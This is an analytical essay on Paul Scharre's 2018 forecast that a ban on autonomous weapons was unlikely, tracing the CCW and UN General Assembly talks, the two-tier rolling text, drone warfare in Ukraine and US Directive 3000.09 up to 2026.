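# Paul Scharre's 2018 prediction that a ban on autonomous weapons was unlikely, and what happened by 2026

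## What Scharre predicted in 2018, and why

An autonomous weapon can find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Campaign groups have pressed for a ban on such weapons since 2013, and governments have been discussing them in Geneva since 2014. In 2018 the American defence analyst Paul Scharre published *Army of None*, a book about these weapons for general readers, and near its end he judged that a ban was unlikely. In November 2026 a conference in Geneva extended the government talks without committing to a binding treaty.

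Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who worked at the Pentagon from 2008 to 2013. He led the group there that drafted the US policy on autonomy in weapons, as Nathaniel Lewis noted in his review *Army of None*. By 2018 he was running the technology programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

### Who chooses the target

Scharre sorts weapons by the part a human plays in choosing what they attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a human has chosen. In *Army of None*, a 2018 Carnegie Council talk, he gives the HARM as one example, a missile that US aircraft fire at enemy radars. The pilot launches it at a known radar, and the missile steers itself towards the signal. Nobody can call it back, but it has very little room to roam. Scharre compares it to a police dog sent after a fleeing suspect.

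A supervised autonomous weapon searches for, selects and attacks targets on its own while a person watches and can step in. Aegis, the system of radars, computers and missiles that protects US warships, can work this way. Michael Klare explained in another review titled *Army of None* (2018) that in its "auto-special" mode, Aegis fires at whatever it has identified as a hostile plane or missile unless the crew aborts the shot. Navies want such a mode because more missiles can arrive than any crew could handle one by one. At least thirty countries had defensive weapons of this kind, according to CNAS's page on *Army of None* (2018).

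Fully autonomous weapons have no human supervisor. Scharre's example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that can circle for up to two and a half hours and search hundreds of kilometres for enemy radars. The person who launches it doesn't need to know where a radar is, or even that there is one. Turkey, China, India and South Korea have all acquired the Harpy, and China has reportedly built its own version.

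Fully autonomous weapons already existed in 2018, so a "preemptive" ban meant one that came before they were in wide use. Scharre wanted to know why they were still rare. People in the US Navy told him about an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, in service in the 1980s, which could fly a search pattern over the horizon looking for Soviet ships. A ship carried only a few of these expensive missiles, and its captain had little reason to fire one without knowing where the enemy was. The Navy retired the missile in the 1990s. Scharre pointed out that drones weaken the captain's objection, because a drone that finds nothing can come home.

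### The prediction

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties as of 2026. Most of its rules are in protocols, each a binding agreement on one kind of weapon, such as weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. The parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a new protocol or prevent negotiations on it from starting. A protocol binds only the states that join it, but a state that does not intend to join can still block it.

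After three years of informal meetings, the parties agreed in December 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons. It first met in November 2017, according to a collection of expert papers from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017). Scharre took part in the talks and was unimpressed by their pace. He said in 2018 that they had added up to about five weeks, and that the first year had been spent persuading delegates that the subject was not drones.

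In chapter 21 of *Army of None*, Scharre wrote that a ban on fully autonomous weapons is "unlikely to succeed". In Geneva, he wrote, it is "almost certain not to pass in the CCW, where consensus is needed". Even if states did adopt a ban, he expected that in a war "nations will flip the switch, and quickly". He had already raised doubts about a ban in *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017), an article published with the World Economic Forum that September, a month after more than 100 heads of robotics and AI companies sent the UN an open letter about the dangers of autonomous weapons.

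Scharre's prediction contains two claims. The first is that states will probably not agree to a ban, and almost certainly not in the CCW. The second is that a ban would not last once its members were fighting. Every CCW meeting provides evidence about the first claim, but the second can't be tested directly until states that have accepted a ban go to war with each other.

"Unlikely to succeed" could mean either that states would not adopt a ban or that a ban would not restrain their armies. Scharre judges success by what armies do. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), which restates his theory, does not count an agreement as successful if it fails to restrain states. By that measure, if every state signed a treaty and then ignored it, he would be right about success but wrong about adoption. He also gave no date or probability, so a treaty could refute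 his claim about adoption, but no number of failed meetings could conclusively confirm it. His "almost certain" applies only to the CCW. He said nothing stronger than "unlikely" about a treaty that willing states might make elsewhere.

### Why some bans last

Scharre based his prediction on the history of arms control, which he sets out in chapters 20 and 21. He finds that whether a ban succeeds depends mostly on how horrible people think the weapon is, how useful militaries think it is, and how many states have to cooperate.

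A weapon's usefulness tends to outweigh its horror when states decide whether to give it up. Nuclear weapons are far worse than chemical ones, yet the states that have them keep them because they are decisive. Gas is useful too, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, but it does not win wars, and most states have given it up. A weapon is also easier to control when only a handful of countries can make it, because a few defectors can bring a treaty down.

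Restraint also depends on a clear line, such as "no gas", and some way of seeing whether others are keeping to it. Rules that allow a weapon for some purposes and forbid it for others have done badly in wartime, while complete bans have done better. Scharre's main examples of these partial rules are those on submarines and bombers. The 1907 Hague rules prohibited air attacks on "undefended" cities, but their drafters had not foreseen how little air defences would do to stop large bomber raids.

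Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter much less. On Scharre's account, armies hold back because they expect the enemy to retaliate in kind. Germany and Britain at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. Then in August 1940 some German crews strayed off course in the dark and hit London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the Blitz followed, although the law had not changed. Similarly, the major powers all had poison gas and did not use it on one another, but Japan used it against China, which had none. The United States and the Soviet Union both held back from deploying neutron bombs on any large scale, even without a treaty.

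The theory's value as a forecast is uncertain, because the cases are few and it is easy to call a weapon horrible once states have banned it. Scharre and Lamberth admit that the process is "not always logical", and that nobody has fully explained why it is worse for a laser to blind a soldier than for a bullet to kill him. The part about usefulness has better support. Two other scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, separately studied past attempts to ban weapons, and both ranked a weapon's effectiveness as the most important factor or close to it.

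Blinding lasers, which CCW states banned in 1995, are the case that fits best. The idea of permanently blinding people disgusted almost everyone. Armies gave up little, since they can still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind a person for a short time. The line was also clear, because the protocol covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness rather than setting limits on power or wavelength, which new technology might have overtaken. This preemptive ban came out of the same consensus forum that Scharre dismissed as a route to banning autonomous weapons, which suggests that the consensus rule blocks a ban only when some state thinks it has something to lose.

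Autonomous weapons do much worse on the same test. People disagree about how horrible they are, since a Harpy would kill a person much as any other warhead does, and some experts even expect such weapons to spare civilians. People are troubled that no human made the decision to kill. There is hardly any dispute that the weapons are useful. Russia was already jamming the links to American drones over Syria, and a drone that has lost its link can either go home or carry on by itself. Scharre asked his audience at the Carnegie Council whether the owners of such a drone would want it to wait for permission if it came across a mobile missile launcher in North Korea.

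A ban would also involve many states. Some 90 countries had drones in 2018, and commercial companies working on products like self-driving cars were developing much of the rest of the technology. A clear line would have to separate the forbidden weapons from systems like Aegis, which their owners have no intention of giving up.

A ban would also be hard to verify. Satellites can count ships and missile silos, but nobody can see a weapon's software from outside, and Scharre warned in his chapter for UNODA that the difference between a permitted weapon and a forbidden one may lie entirely in its software. A drone that needs human approval to fire could be reprogrammed to fire without it, which is the "switch" of his prediction. In a war, a state whose links were jammed and which suspected that the enemy had already made this change would be under strong pressure to make it too. Fear of retaliation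 restrains a state only if it expects to be caught. Mutual suspicion makes the problem worse, and Klare quoted the book's remark that the main reason for building fully autonomous weapons at all seemed to be "the assumption that others might do so".

Scharre's claim about whether a ban would last follows fairly directly from all this. His claim about whether states would adopt one follows less directly, because a theory about which bans last does not establish which ones states will sign, so he relied on the politics for that claim.

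### The politics in Geneva

States had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, as the foreword to the UNODA volume acknowledges, and each contributor to the volume uses a different one. The definition that Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross gives there covers some missile defences already in service. He did not mean that all of them should be illegal, but a ban that used his wording would cover weapons that dozens of armies own. Scharre argued that once some groups call for a ban, every definition becomes "fraught", because whoever chooses the definition also decides who has to disarm. In *War Machines*, her review of the book, Stephanie Carvin (2018) raised the same difficulty, arguing that it is hard to see how states could begin to discuss a ban if they cannot say what "meaningful human control" is.

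Scharre also noted that campaign groups were leading the push for a ban, and that the states that had joined them were "not major military powers". He said that for most of these states the ban was "an attempt to tie the hands of more powerful nations" and had little to do with protecting civilians. That claim about motives is hard to prove, but his prediction doesn't depend on it, because a consensus forum can't adopt a ban unless the powerful states agree.

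### Four options

In Chapter 21, Scharre sets out four things that states might try, including a full ban, which he expected to fail.

Scharre also considered a ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons, which target people rather than objects such as radars or ships. He thought this more feasible than a full ban. According to *Book review* (2018) by Drone Wars, a group critical of armed drones, his reason was that such weapons would have little military use and could do a great deal of harm. That shifts the balance between horror and usefulness in his own test toward a ban. The rule would also be simpler, and states could keep the autonomous weapons they already relied on, such as Aegis and the Harpy, because those attack objects.

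At the Carnegie Council, Scharre explained why people are difficult targets for autonomous weapons. In Afghanistan he had seen many armed men who were only guarding their property against bandits. The laws of war also protect soldiers who surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. If a machine used a fixed test for surrender, such as raised arms and a white cloth, enemies could learn it and fake surrender to get closer, while a human might see through the trick. He said one could argue that this reason alone is enough to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but he was not taking that position himself.

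A more modest option is a code of conduct, or "rules of the road", with no legal force. If law matters as little as Scharre thinks, that is not much of a drawback. A code might suit incidents like one he described in the same talk, in which China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and later returned it. A future encounter could involve robots on both sides, one of them programmed to shoot if anything grabs it. But in Scharre's account of history, rules that allowed some conduct and forbade other conduct broke down in wartime, so a code looks better suited to preventing accidents between states at peace.

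The remaining option is a general principle that human judgment must play a part in decisions to use lethal force. At the GGE's first session, Scharre had urged delegates to think this way. In *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts* (2017), he asked them which decisions in war they would still want people to make if they had every technology they could imagine. He said the technology would keep changing, but "the human stays the same".

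A principle of human involvement avoids the fight over definitions and starts from a view that states share. Carvin quotes Scharre as observing that no country had called it acceptable to have "no human involvement whatsoever" in such decisions. But the principle might rule out very little. General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the US military, wanted people kept in control of war. Scharre noted that Selva was not offering to sign a treaty or promising that a person would trigger every attack.

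Scharre presents these options as a range and does not plainly recommend one. He ends the book by calling on states to work out which uses of autonomy are appropriate and which "go too far". The options are therefore not forecasts in the way his remarks on the ban are.

### The case for a ban

The groups calling for a ban had heard most of these arguments before. Human Rights Watch helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Its December 2016 report, *Making the Case*, answers sixteen objections to a treaty that would prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. The report argues that a soldier has to read intentions from a tone of voice or a gesture to tell a fighter from a civilian, and that a machine is unlikely to do this reliably. It also argues that judging whether an attack is proportionate takes common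 sense about the situation at that moment, which no programmer can supply in advance. Finally, it argues that if the weapon killed unlawfully there might be nobody to punish, because the commander did not order that attack, the programmer could not foresee it, and the machine has no intentions for a court to examine.

Most of the report's arguments are about why states should ban the weapons, and a reader could accept those and still agree with Scharre that a ban was unlikely. Two of its arguments directly dispute his prediction.

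Human Rights Watch concludes that only a complete ban will work, because once a weapon is in the arsenal its use spreads. Defenders of cluster munitions used to say that an army could fire them lawfully at a lone target in an empty desert, but armies then used them in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Scharre's own history largely supports this conclusion, since he too finds that when some uses of a weapon are permitted, prohibitions on its other uses tend to fail. He and Human Rights Watch disagree about whether the states that matter would ever accept a complete ban.

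The other argument is about whether to ban the weapons before they enter arsenals, as Human Rights Watch wanted. Scharre agrees that it can be easier to give up a weapon an army does not yet depend on, but he adds that nobody yet knows how useful such a weapon is, which tempts states to find out. France and Germany both developed poison gas, despite a ban that predated the First World War, because they hoped it would be decisive.

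Sean Welsh (2018) raised two further objections in a review also called *Army of None*. On 13 April 2018, after the book had gone to print, China became the first permanent member of the UN Security Council to declare support for some kind of ban. This undercuts the remark about major military powers, but it weakens the prediction less, because a consensus forum would still need all the other powers to agree. It was also unclear which weapons China was offering to give up, since its definition of an autonomous weapon was, in Welsh's words, "somewhat 'non-standard'". The campaigners still added China to their list of supporters.

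Welsh also pointed out that campaign groups had driven the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel landmines by appealing directly to the public, suggesting that such a campaign could work again. Scharre replies in the book that landmines had already done visible harm when that campaign began, and that democracies took up its cause. Autonomous weapons had no such record of victims in 2018. The reply is good but incomplete, because blinding lasers were banned without such a record.

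Supporters of a landmine ban made their treaty outside the CCW, so no objecting country could block it. Twenty years later, as Ronald Arkin noted in the UNODA volume, China, Russia, the United States and 34 other countries had still not joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would count against Scharre's prediction that a ban was unlikely to be adopted, but it would not bind the countries with the largest arsenals.

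## The talks in Geneva and New York, 2018 to 2025

Scharre thought a ban on all fully autonomous weapons was unlikely. By 2025 most of the governments asking for a treaty wanted something narrower, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. Its supporters had also taken the subject to the UN General Assembly in New York, where no single state can block a resolution.

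### From a full ban to two tiers

In August 2018, four months after Scharre's book came out, Austria, Brazil and Chile asked for a CCW mandate to negotiate a binding agreement on meaningful human control. The GGE instead agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the CCW's parties endorsed in November 2019. The principles are not binding and prohibit no weapon. They affirm that international humanitarian law (the laws of war) applies to autonomous weapons, and that humans stay responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. They also describe the CCW as an appropriate forum for the subject, a position that Russia and India later repeated in New York. The principles came close to the last of Scharre's four options, a general principle of human involvement, and had the same weakness, since it was hard to name a weapon they ruled out.

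The campaign for a full ban had stalled. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had worked for a ban since 2013, wrote in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology) that 30 countries supported one. He blamed the deadlock on the American and Russian governments, which he said had some support from Britain, Israel and Australia.

In late 2019 Russell and other advocates met opponents of a ban at a private house in Boston to look for a compromise. One idea was to prohibit only weapons below a certain weight and explosive payload. That would rule out swarms of tiny drones that hunt people, while letting the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. An 1868 declaration against exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams offered a precedent, and by Russell's account it still roughly holds. He thought such a deal would be better than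 nothing, but he expected manufacturers to keep pushing against the size limit, and he disliked that states would in practice be accepting that machines may decide whom to kill.

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed a different compromise, which gained support. It recommended that states adopt new binding rules prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal, with limits on their targets and on the duration, area and scale of their use. States could use them only where there are no civilians, and under the supervision of people who could step in and switch them off.

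The prohibition on targeting people is almost the same as the antipersonnel ban that Scharre had thought more feasible than a full ban. The ICRC would also restrict weapons that attack objects, which might shorten the time the Harpy can spend searching for radars.

Many supporters of the two-tier approach want less than this. *Artificial intelligence and international security*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), described the approach as prohibiting weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law and limiting the others. It added that states still disagreed about which weapons belong in which tier. The choice matters because using a weapon that cannot comply with the law is already illegal, while an autonomous weapon that targets enemy soldiers may be lawful today.

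### The Sixth Review Conference

Supporters of a treaty had hopes for the CCW Review Conference in December 2021 because Review Conferences can set new mandates. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and New Zealand were among the states that wanted to negotiate binding rules. The United States offered a non-binding code of conduct, and Russia also opposed a treaty. The Japan Times reported that Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked any progress towards binding measures, and that the conference's outcome did not reflect eight years of work.

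The parties gave the GGE ten days of meetings in 2022 to consider proposals and develop possible measures, again by consensus. Scharre had expected this outcome from a consensus forum. Russell concluded that the diplomacy would inevitably move to the General Assembly. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reports that 70 states delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons in 2022, and that Austria and its partners built their later General Assembly resolutions on it.

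### The 2026 target

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set the 2026 target in a July 2023 policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the brief and quoted its recommendation that states "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument". The treaty would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war, and it would regulate all other autonomous weapons.

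That October, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly appealed for a treaty. Human Rights Watch (2023) summarised the appeal as a call to "negotiate a new international treaty by 2026", which could mean either starting or finishing negotiations by then. Guterres clarified this in his 2024 report on autonomous weapons, where he again asked states to conclude negotiations by 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo*, 2024).

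In December 2024, states noted the UN Secretary-General's calls to "urgently conclude" negotiations in the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). A year later, in the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), they noted his calls to "commence" them. Neither resolution mentions the 2026 date. The change of verb may explain why some accounts treat 2026 as a date for starting talks. Negotiations had still not begun by December 2025.

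### The rolling text

In November 2023 the CCW's parties gave the GGE a new mandate, reproduced in the *Final report* (2025) of the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW. It required the group to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument" but left open what kind of instrument. The group would meet ten days a year and report to the next Review Conference, in November 2026, though the parties hoped it would finish by the end of 2025.

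"Instrument" could mean a treaty or a political declaration, so states could work on the same draft without agreeing on which they wanted. But the GGE could not turn the draft into law. Article 36's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons*, a briefing from a British campaign group, pointed out that states had no mandate to negotiate a legal instrument, and Stop Killer Robots complained that nothing obliged states to adopt any text they produced.

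The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced the draft in August 2024. It is called the rolling text because he revised it as the talks went on. Delegates spent much of that first session on terminology, especially how to characterise an autonomous weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*. They were still arguing about it in September 2025.

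By 18 December 2025, the status date of its *Rolling text* (2025), the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) had provisionally agreed on wording that covers any system that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Nothing was final until the whole text was agreed. A system still counts if a person has set the target's parameters in advance, so the Harpy appears to qualify. A clause leaves room to exclude certain types later.

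Scharre had expected states to fight over any definition of autonomous weapons, but a definition carries much less risk for them under the two-tier approach. They can accept a broad one because most of the weapons it covers will be regulated rather than banned.

The prohibitions are narrow, and most of them restate what the law already forbids for any weapon. States may not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that otherwise cannot comply with the laws of war. They also may not use one whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, or aim one at civilians. They may not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully, though they may keep or acquire a small number for training and developing countermeasures.

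The conditions on all other weapons go further. The draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the other phrase that delegates disputed in September 2025, and lists ways to achieve it. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. They should prevent it from significantly changing its own mission, including through machine learning while in use, and make sure they can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself. The draft uses "should" for these measures, but "shall" or "must" for its firmest rules.

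The text does not include the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. One recommended measure would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objects". Read literally, this would spare soldiers as well as civilians, but its stated purpose is to protect civilians. So by the end of 2025 the talks had not produced an explicit ban on targeting people, the option Scharre had rated above a full ban.

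The draft also does not resolve Scharre's worry about verification. States would review and test their own weapons, investigate their own incidents, and share their practices only if they wished. Because the definition depends on what a weapon "can" do, a drone with a built-in autonomous mode would arguably fall under it even with that mode switched off. The draft provides no outside inspectors to check for such a mode.

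### The statement by 42 states

On 5 September 2025, the last day of the GGE session, Brazil read out a statement for 39 CCW parties and three observers. In the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), the 42 states called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and said they were ready to move towards negotiations "within the CCW". The group included France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan, but not the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel or Britain.

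The group did not specify that the result should be legally binding. It cited the CCW's existing protocols, which are binding, as an example, but the phrase "an instrument" kept the mandate's ambiguity. The states were also offering to negotiate from a draft that did not explicitly ban antipersonnel weapons. Their readiness to negotiate is good evidence that they supported regulation, but little evidence that they supported the kind of ban Scharre discussed.

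In November 2025, *Working paper* (2025) by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland repeated the statement with Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria as new supporters. In *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025), Stop Killer Robots added these four to the original 42 and announced 46 supporters. The official paper lists 44, because it no longer includes Malawi and Samoa. Of those 44 states, 42 are CCW parties, about a third of all parties to the convention.

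They submitted the paper to a forum that was struggling to hold meetings. In November 2024 Russia had refused to accept the rules of procedure for the parties' annual meeting, which took up much of the first day and forced the rest to go ahead informally. In 2025 three regional groups reported that they had no candidate to chair that year's meeting. Uganda's ambassador eventually took the job on the understanding that the meeting would be cut from three days to one and have no general debate, and according to Stop Killer Robots it lasted half an hour.

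### The votes in New York

Austria put forward a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly each year from 2023 to 2025. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on a draft before the full Assembly does. Each count below gives the states in favour, against and abstaining.

| Year | First Committee | General Assembly | States against in the General Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
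| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Votes in favour fell from 164 to 152 in 2023 mostly because fewer countries voted. The roll call for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) shows that 26 countries did not vote on 22 December. Niger, which had voted against in committee, abstained.

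These majorities are large because the resolutions asked for little. In 2023 the Assembly asked Guterres to gather states' views and write a report. In 2024 it arranged two days of informal consultations in New York, open to countries outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots complained that a small number of "highly-militarised states" had forced the sponsors to narrow the 2024 draft. Ninety-six states attended the consultations in May 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Russia's delegate dismissed them as a repetition of well-known positions, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

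The 2025 resolution did not arrange further consultations. The Assembly called on CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations" and encouraged states in general terms to keep talking. The Assembly did not open negotiations in any of the three years, and states that voted to note the Secretary-General's call did not commit themselves to a treaty. Still, Human Rights Watch (2024) counted more than 100 countries that considered a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions necessary.

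Russia voted against all three resolutions. In the 2023 debate, summarised in the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), its delegate argued that these weapons can outperform a human operator and reduce mistakes, and that existing law needs no adapting. Russia opposed any legally binding instrument and regarded the GGE as the only suitable forum. The GGE decides by consensus, so Russia can block an agreement there.

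The United States voted for the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 and against the one in 2025. Its earlier votes were not votes for a treaty. In 2023 its delegate welcomed a report from the Secretary-General but rejected any parallel process that might undermine the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The 2025 resolution dropped the New York consultations, which brought it closer to that position than the 2024 one, so the reversal was probably due more to a change of policy in Washington than to the wording. That autumn, in its *Explanation of vote* on a separate resolution about military AI, the Trump administration promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".

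The Assembly voted separately on some paragraphs. Five states voted against the one that referred to future negotiations, and three voted against the one that noted the Secretary-General's calls, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

India moved the other way, voting against in 2023, abstaining in 2024 and voting in favour in 2025. The resolution it supported left the question of a treaty open. India (2025) thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns, insisted that the CCW was the right forum and noted that the GGE's mandate did not prejudge the nature of the instrument.

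Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained in the 2024 vote after voting in favour the year before, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The war in Ukraine may have made them warier of limits on a technology they might need, or they may have disliked the plan for talks in New York. Of the six, only Poland abstained again in 2025.

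### Who led, and who held back

In 2018 Scharre wrote that campaign groups were leading the push for a ban and that the states supporting them were not major military powers. The first point was out of date by 2025, when Austria was leading the effort in New York and Brazil was speaking for the group in Geneva. The heads of the UN and the ICRC had set the deadline. Campaigners were now criticizing the governments in the lead. Stop Killer Robots called both the 2024 and 2025 resolutions "extremely disappointing" for failing to launch negotiations.

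The remark about military powers needs a smaller correction. France, which has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the Security Council, signed up to negotiate. Pakistan also has nuclear weapons. It is hard to believe that France was trying to constrain more powerful nations, the motive Scharre saw in most supporters of a ban. But the two-tier instrument France was backing falls short of a ban and would probably leave most of France's options open.

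China, Britain and the United States did not join the 42. China had declared support for some kind of ban in 2018 but abstained on all three Assembly resolutions. Britain voted for the first two. The United States was further from supporting a treaty at the end of 2025 than it had been in 2023.

Stop Killer Robots argued that getting a treaty mattered more than which forum produced it. Willing states could have followed the landmine campaign's example and negotiated elsewhere, but the 42 states had offered to negotiate within the CCW, where Russia could block negotiations.

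## Weapons in use and voluntary rules, 2018 to 2026

Scharre argued against a full ban because he considered autonomous weapons useful, but he supported a narrower ban on those that target people because he considered them much less useful. Diplomats in Geneva could not settle either point, but the wars fought since 2018, especially the war in Ukraine, provide some evidence.

In *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, a Harvard International Review interview from the early 2020s, Scharre gave two compelling reasons to take the human out of an attack entirely. One is speed, because a rocket-propelled grenade will hit a vehicle before its crew can approve a response. The other is lost communications, for example when a robotic aircraft deep in enemy airspace is jammed. In 2018 he had argued that neither reason gives armies much need for autonomous weapons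 that target people, because a soldier on foot moves far more slowly than a missile, and losing the chance to attack one soldier matters far less than letting a mobile missile launcher escape.

### What armies have used

American forces reportedly used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, in their operations in Iran in 2026. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, says Claude was part of a larger military platform called the Maven Smart System, and that its tasks included assessing intelligence and planning strikes. A model in that role advises the people who choose the targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon in Scharre's sense.

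The difference shrinks if those people approve whatever the software suggests. Michael Horowitz oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023. According to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he sees more danger in generals who trust their dashboards too much than in killer drones. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

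In Ukraine, the pressure to automate comes largely from jamming. Most drones there need a pilot. In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Scharre (2024) described how each army jams the other's links or traces them to find and attack the pilot. One remedy is to let the drone steer itself for the last stretch of flight. The pilot picks a target and locks the drone onto it, and the drone continues if the link fails. Both armies have also flown drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. A person still chooses the target in both cases, so these weapons are semi-autonomous, like the HARM.

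There is much less evidence of drones choosing targets themselves. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker claimed that its Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. Scharre noted that nobody had independently verified this, though he had no doubt that the necessary technology existed.

An earlier case, from Libya, is also disputed. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described the drone as able to attack without a data link to an operator. Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, later called it "autonomous" in Foreign Affairs. But the panel did not establish that the drone chose its own targets in the attack or that it killed anyone. The manufacturer said an operator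 must authorise each strike.

In late 2025 Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that tens of thousands of drones were operating on the front lines in Ukraine and that people were controlling most of them remotely. He thought armies would probably use autonomous weapons in isolated cases over the next five to ten years, and perhaps more widely in 15 to 20 years. He attributed the delay mostly to armies, which buy slowly and have to experiment to learn how to fight with anything new. He pointed out that US Air Force crews still put on flight suits to fly drones from a cockpit on the ground.

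That forecast may be too slow. Scharre said in the same interview that AI progress kept surprising him and that things he might once have expected by 2040 were already happening.

### Do weapons that hunt people have little military value?

Small drones are plainly valuable against people, since both armies in Ukraine use them to attack individual soldiers. But Scharre's premise depends on how much more an army would gain if the drone also chose whom to attack. The drones' use in Ukraine does not refute it, because a human pilot can find and choose the targets.

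It would probably gain more than he allowed in 2018. Drones that attack soldiers, like those that attack radars, depend on links that the enemy can jam. Scharre acknowledged in his 2024 essay that armies could upgrade any of these drones to keep operating when jammed.

Another reason to make drones autonomous is that they need fewer pilots. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that 10,000 drones at the front need 10,000 people to fly them, whereas one person could launch a swarm of 100 autonomous drones and tell them where to go and what to do. Needing fewer pilots matters as much against infantry as against tanks, and perhaps more, because there are many more soldiers to find. Scharre did not apply this point to antipersonnel weapons, but it weakens his claim that armies have little use for them.

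He also said that an army could test an autonomous weapon fairly well for a war like the one in Ukraine, because it would already know the conditions. In peacetime, armies have to guess where they will fight and what the enemy will do.

However, onboard guidance and fibre-optic cables already overcome much of the jamming while leaving the choice of target to a person. People are also still better at some parts of that decision. Scharre expected that AI might come to tell a rifle from a rake more reliably than people do, but judging whether a man with a rifle is an enemy requires knowing who carries rifles in that area and why.

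It therefore no longer seems safe to assume that antipersonnel autonomous weapons have low military value. Nobody has shown that letting drones choose which people to attack gives an army a large advantage, but there is more reason to expect one than there was in 2018. The harm an antipersonnel ban would prevent could still justify it, but the ban would be harder to achieve because, in Scharre's account of arms control, a weapon's usefulness tends to outweigh its horror.

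Scharre had not drawn this conclusion by 2024, when he wrote that the harm these weapons could do "far exceeds their military value". He supported this claim with his earlier argument that machines would struggle to recognise lawful targets. The argument is a good reason to expect harm, but it doesn't show that the military value is low.

### American policy

The United States does not prohibit autonomous weapons, whether they target people or objects. Its policy is Directive 3000.09, which Scharre's group at the Pentagon first drafted. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), all weapons the directive covers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

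A commander can exercise this judgment earlier, when deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so a person does not have to approve each attack. The directive also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its operators intended, and if it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the weapon must be tested again.

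Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive came out, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

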